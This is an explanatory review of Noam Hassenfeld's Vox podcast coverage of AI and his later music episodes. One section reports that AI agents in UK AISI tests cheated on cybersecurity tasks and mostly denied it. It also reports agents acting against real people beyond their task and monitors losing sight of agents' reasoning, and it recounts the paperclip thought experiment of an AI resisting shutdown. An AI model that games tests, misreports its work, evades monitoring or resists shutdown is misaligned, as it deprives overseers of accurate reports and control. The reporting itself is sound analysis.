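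This objection is weaker than it sounds if the only problem is that nobody understands the system. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it worked, because trials showed that it helped. The harder problem is that a trial tests a drug for a particular condition, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. A hiring tool can be tested much more like a drug than ChatGPT can.

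Hassenfeld also objects that regulation hasn't done much to hold big technology companies accountable. OpenAI was publicly asking for rules in 2023, and Samuel says the cynical reading is that it was doing what Mark Zuckerberg had done for Facebook. Zuckerberg supported regulation in public while the company kept control of its data and avoided proper outside audits.

Hassenfeld then mentions an op-ed in *Time* by a "major AI researcher" who wanted an indefinite ban on AI research. This was Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", from March 2023. His proposal was narrower than a ban on all AI research, but much more drastic than a listener would guess. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the shutdown of the big computing clusters that run them, and a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model.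 Governments would enforce these rules, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke them.

Samuel replies that a ban would sacrifice possible benefits such as new drugs. Yudkowsky had considered an exception for AI trained only on biology problems, though he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. Hassenfeld mentions neither this exception nor Yudkowsky's reason for the ban, which was that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. If Yudkowsky is right, losing some new medicines is a weak objection, but Samuel was weighing the benefits against a smaller danger.

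She would rather slow down. Developers could stop making AI more powerful for a few years, or continue their research but delay releasing the results. Hassenfeld adds that governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips or give more money to university researchers, who have less need to make a profit. He calls a slowdown "a pretty big ask" when companies stand to make so much money.

Samuel answers that societies have held back from human cloning and some genetic experiments. Cloning people never offered companies or armies much advantage, though, so there was less to give up. She also fears the world will wait for a catastrophe before acting, as it did with nuclear weapons.

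### Over-reliance and misbehaving agents in 2026

Hassenfeld's main conclusion is that "right now" the most likely catastrophe might have less to do with the Terminator than with how people use and come to rely on AI. In 2023 people mostly used chatbots to answer questions or write text. By 2026 they also used AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and some of these had behaved in ways nobody intended.

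*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI warned that its monitor could have missed some cheating. In another AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

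Cheating on a test is close to what the boat did and doesn't require hostility to people, but the boat could not deny what it had done. Piper had said that her scenario wasn't about "the AI trying to trick you", and an agent that cheats and then won't admit it comes close to doing that. Such a case doesn't fit easily into Hassenfeld's contrast between careless people and a villainous machine.

These incidents don't prove that over-reliance does less harm. Researchers watch agents closely during tests and can review the records afterwards. Rejected job applicants might never know an employer used an algorithm, as critics told Dastin, so the damage from a bad hiring tool is much harder to count. The two dangers also make each other worse, since a misbehaving agent can do more harm when people have given it wide access and stopped checking its work.

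Samuel's worry that an AI monitor might be deceptive has become a practical concern. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that a language model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that it can block something harmful. Their tests for AISI indicate that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Anthropic's newer models, as Lindsey reported, do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes even a perfectly reliable monitor less useful because it has less to read.

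The European law Samuel praised now exists, but its rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so the law would cover a tool like Amazon's. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for such uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and most of the law's other rules since August 2026. The law does not cover military AI, so it does not address the arms race Piper described.

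One reason for the delay supports Hassenfeld's objection about agreed tests. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies could use to show that their high-risk systems comply, and had published only one standard by October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo is dissatisfied with the postponement despite thinking that the law demands too much of high-risk systems.

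Hassenfeld's judgement was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023. It is harder to defend for agents that can act on the internet, although people still decide how much access to give them.

He ends by hoping that companies, research institutions and governments will "at the very least stay skeptical" and be honest about how little they know. The Uber crash suggests that this isn't enough. Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes, and told its operators to watch the road with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But it had only one operator in each car, and no adequate way to deal with lapses in that person's attention. Hassenfeld's last question to listeners is whether these risks are worth it, and he doesn't answer it.

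## Hassenfeld and Unexplainable since The Black Box

*Today, Explained*, the news programme where Hassenfeld had started at Vox, reran both Black Box episodes under new titles in September 2023. "Even AI's creators don't understand it" aired on 1 September as "We don't know how AI works…". The new title is blunter and less accurate, because researchers know a great deal about how AI works, including every step of the training. The episode's description is more precise: the people who create and study tools like ChatGPT "don't understand exactly how it's doing what it does".

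Hassenfeld reported and produced *We don't know how AI works…* (2023) and wrote its music, according to the episode's credits. Brian Resnick and Katherine Wells edited it, and three people checked the facts. The show's largest AI project since then came from a colleague.

### Good Robot

*Good Robot* is a four-part series about the people who build AI and the people who fear it, hosted by Julia Longoria, an award-winning audio documentary maker. Vox (2025) announced the series on 5 March 2025 and said that Longoria would become a permanent co-host of Unexplainable alongside Hassenfeld, Byrd Pinkerton and Meradith Hoddinott. Unexplainable made the series with Future Perfect, the Vox section where Kelsey Piper wrote, and released the episodes on 12, 15, 19 and 22 March. Longoria had spent a year on the subject, according to *The beliefs AI is built on*, an interview on the podcast The Gray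 Area.

Hassenfeld apparently had no part in the series. The first episode's credits list Gabrielle Berbey as producer, Diane Hodson and Katherine Wells as editors, and David Herman as composer of the score. The opinions in the series belong to Longoria and her guests.

The first episode, which The TED AI Show reran as *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), is about how some people came to expect an AI apocalypse and whether Longoria should be afraid too. It opens with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI resists attempts to switch it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and eventually turns the whole galaxy into them. Longoria took a microphone to a San Francisco Bay Area gathering of rationalists, an online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog.

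Yudkowsky was an unnamed "major AI researcher" who wanted a ban in The Black Box, but here he gets most of an episode. Piper, who first found his ideas at 15 through his Harry Potter fan fiction, summarizes them as the claims that superintelligent AI is possible, perhaps within our lifetimes, and that building it safely is extremely hard. In Longoria's account, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, accepted the first claim and neglected the second. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with the company's existence. Piper thinks that was a little cruel, because Yudkowsky expects OpenAI to cause a catastrophe and told Longoria, "I did not get the thing I wanted."

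Hassenfeld's episodes lacked this history. In 2023 he explained what the boat in the lagoon had done wrong, but not why a company would try to build something it believed might be dangerous. Piper's answer then was mostly about cost and competition. Good Robot adds that some founders were thinking about superintelligence long before there was much money to be made from it.

Knowing where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, though. Longoria describes Yudkowsky's sparkly gold hat, the polyamory in the community and the religious overtones of talk about superintelligence, and a listener could easily judge the argument by the people who make it. The technical explanations are also weaker than in The Black Box. She treats Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, as an early spellchecker and a language model trained on the dictionary. Clippy was neither;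 it offered help with the software, and an ordinary spellchecker of that time looked words up in a list.

She does find a good substitute for the boat in a story from the writer Brian Christian. A little girl sweeps the floor, her father praises her, and she tips the dirt back out so that she can sweep it up again. The story illustrates the same fault that Hassenfeld described, and listeners can follow it without knowing anything about video games. She also connects Yudkowsky's fears to Hassenfeld's subject. Yudkowsky thought the best hope was an AI whose makers understood every decision it made, and large language models are the opposite.

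When Longoria asked rationalists how a catastrophe might happen, they kept giving her more thought experiments. She came away more worried about what AI was already doing. Someone asking in late 2026 could at least hear about real cases of agents misbehaving in AISI's tests, though these fall far short of extinction.

The second episode, "Everything is not awesome", covers people who think talk of apocalypse distracts from existing harms, and who is responsible for those harms. According to Vox, the third starts with a parable about a drowning child. The parable comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child in a pond should also give money to save children far away. His argument helped inspire effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Vox's *Future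 Perfect* describes the last episode, "Who, me?", as being about what ordinary people can do.

Longoria also disclosed a conflict of interest that Hassenfeld didn't have in July 2023. Vox Media, the parent company, had since signed a partnership with OpenAI, and she told listeners that OpenAI was probably training its models on the words she was speaking.

Unexplainable may have covered AI again since The Black Box, but there is little sign of another AI series. The Pod Engine and Netflix listings for "How does creativity work?", from 26 October 2026, don't mention AI, though the title would suit an episode about it.

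### How to write chaos

Much of Hassenfeld's recent reporting has been on sound and music. The Unexplainable episode *Composing chaos*, released on 8 October 2025, is about his favourite piece of music, *In C*, which the American composer Terry Riley wrote in 1964. It is part of an occasional series on what he calls personal unexplainables, things that people on the show love without knowing why.

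*In C* consists of 53 short melodies that fit on a single page. Any number of people can play it, on any instruments. They all play the melodies in the same order, repeating each one as often as they like before moving on, and a steady pulse usually keeps them together. Hassenfeld plays a colleague extracts from versions for voices, for solo cello with a loop pedal, and for a Japanese psychedelic rock band. He also quotes a critic who thought an endless loop of the piece might be a modern idea of hell.

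No two performances match, because players choose how many times to repeat each melody. A single player choosing only between ten and eleven repeats of each would have 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, ways to play the piece, and each additional player multiplies that number.

Hassenfeld wanted to know how a composer writes chaos on purpose, because he had found it hard to write even a few seconds of it. He had *In C* in mind when he wrote the Unexplainable theme, which comes out of nothing, gets very complicated for a moment and disappears. Its last notes fit the syllables of the show's name, a match his colleague had never noticed.

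His guest was Evan Ziporyn, a clarinettist and composer who produced his favourite recording and estimates that he has played the piece about 500 times. Hassenfeld tells listeners that Ziporyn also teaches the Balinese gamelan ensemble he plays in. The interview is friendly as a result, and nobody in it says much in defence of the critic who thought of hell.

Ziporyn answers that the composer has to let go. He recalls that when he toured with Riley, Riley pointed out that a high G in one melody sounded interesting against a low F sharp in another. Riley could have written the two notes to coincide, but he just told the players to go with it if it happened. Ziporyn also remembers a concert whose well-known hosts insisted on moments that would show them off, and says such planning inhibits the players.

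But the players he describes stay together by listening and adjusting, so the result isn't really chaos, or chance in the sense of rolling dice. He tells newcomers to think of a hike, in which people needn't bunch up but should stay within sight of each other. If players ignored each other, and the time each spent on a melody typically varied by 30 seconds, the differences would build up to about 30 × √k seconds after k melodies. By the end of an hour-long performance, a typical player would be more than three and a half minutes, or about three melodies, early or late. Ziporyn says choices that feel personal are "really influenced by what's going on around you".

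Riley gave the players of *In C* a few rules, and they create most of the order themselves. Hassenfeld compares this to clouds, which behave unpredictably although they are made of simple particles. Ziporyn knows every rule of the piece and still can't explain how everyone realizes at the same moment that it is over.

The episode ends with a version Hassenfeld recorded in high school, during a studio internship where he had little to do. He used what he calls pretty crappy software instruments. In November 2025 he followed the episode with *The Sound Barrier*, about hearing and silence.

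### From a horn antenna to a care home

The episode of 29 April 2026 on "dark matter music" shows his method in more detail, because the script from Vox (2026) includes every music cue. The episode began with his obsession with the antenna that picked up the radiation left over from the Big Bang. He wanted to visit it, then found that the composer Beatie Wolfe had already been there and had asked Bob Wilson, the antenna's most famous user, whether it could transmit as well as receive.

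Wolfe tells this part herself. Hassenfeld interrupts to ask whether the antenna has an ordinary socket for a guitar lead, and she confirms that it does. They first pointed it at the ground and used it as a giant loudspeaker, which was almost inaudible to anyone outside its beam. When they pointed it at the sky, the people standing around it could hear nothing. The music stops at this point in the script, so listeners lose the sound when the people at the antenna did.

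Hassenfeld then explains that the signal weakened as it left the atmosphere, and that by the Moon the cosmic background had drowned it out. But the weakening starts at the antenna, because the beam spreads. Its strength at a distance r is S = PG/4πr², where P is the transmitted power and G is how much the antenna concentrates it in one direction. The Moon is nearly a thousand times as far away as a satellite in low orbit, so the signal is almost a million times weaker there. Detecting it would depend on the size of the receiving antenna.

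Hassenfeld also leaves a bigger gap in the explanation. Wilson at first objected that sound waves can't travel beyond the atmosphere, then told Wolfe he could update the antenna, and Hassenfeld never explains what changed. Presumably the antenna sent out microwaves that carried the music as a pattern, much as a radio station does, and one sentence saying so would have cleared this up.

He introduces himself and the show only after all this. The middle of the episode is a conversation about *Liminal*, an album Wolfe made with Brian Eno, and what they mean by dark matter music. Wolfe recalls sitting in front of a black Mark Rothko painting for nearly half an hour, close to tears, and later learning that ultraviolet light showed many layers she hadn't consciously seen. Hassenfeld says little, but when she describes one track as falling off the world, he offers his own picture of standing in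 a field under the stars, both comforted and anxious.

After the break, they discuss dementia. Wolfe had played new songs at a care home in Portugal, where most of the residents spoke no English, and people who had been asleep began clapping and singing along. Researchers had mostly studied familiar music, which might work by stirring memories. So Wolfe ran a small pilot study in British care homes, with a half-hour performance followed by two weeks of listening on headphones. Hassenfeld reports that most patients responded, although they had never heard the songs.

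He calls the study small, but gives no number of patients and mentions no comparison group. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the music from the effect of a lively visitor in a place where not much happens. Wolfe also composed the music, performed it and tells the story. She says a man named David, whose family had stopped visiting, woke within twenty seconds and later got up to dance. Another patient, Anne, sang after nine months without speaking. Hassenfeld adds that later researchers have also found responses to unfamiliar music, but he doesn't name them or say how large the responses were.

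The score makes these stories harder to doubt. Most of the music in the episode is by Wolfe, and a song called "Little Boy" starts just before David wakes up. The music rises briefly whenever the story pauses. Listeners feel the effect of her songs while hearing how well they work. This is skilful radio and would be fine in a profile of a musician, but it is a poor way to present medical evidence.

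Hassenfeld ends by returning to the Rothko painting as an image of what goes on unseen in people with dementia. He says scientists use "dark matter" for all sorts of unknowns, including unidentified viruses and nutrients, and that music belongs among them. The phrase is much vaguer here than in his first episode, where physicists could at least quantify it. Early on he said he had always figured that space and sound don't mix, but in the credits he mentions that gas around a black hole in Perseus carries a B flat, 57 octaves below middle C.

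### The show in late 2026

Unexplainable had 309 episodes by 4 November 2026, according to Pod Engine, which describes the show as weekly based on its feed. The show's own description on Pod Engine and Apple Podcasts lists Mondays and Wednesdays as release days.

The blurb also lists Hassenfeld, Longoria, Pinkerton and Hoddinott as the team, but Longoria's place on it is uncertain. She was credited as an editorial director on "Composing chaos" and does not appear in the April 2026 credits. In those, Hoddinott runs the show, Melissa Hirsch checks facts and Cristian Ayala does the sound design.

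In July 2026 Netflix bought exclusive rights to video versions of the show, as Variety's *Netflix Inks Exclusive Deal for Video Episodes of Vox Media Podcasts* (2026) reported. By then James Murdoch's company, Lupa Systems, owned the podcast network. Netflix has since listed twenty episodes, on subjects such as black holes, ticklishness and whether to recline a plane seat.

Hassenfeld has also begun to talk more about why questions stay unanswered. In a September episode that Feltman, Scoles and colleagues (2026) republished at Scientific American as *What happened before the big bang?*, he admitted that the show rarely stepped back to consider this, and proposed four categories of unanswered questions. The first covers questions that researchers are working on and just need more time to answer, such as why things smell the way they do.

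One of his favourite mysteries doesn't fit there very well. He told Moskowitz (2026), in *Why we love unexplainable mysteries*, that "we don't know how bicycles work". That is too strong, since engineers have equations that predict the speeds at which a riderless bicycle will keep itself upright. But, as he went on to say, they lack a simple explanation of why it does. Sam Bowman had told him much the same about neural networks three years earlier.
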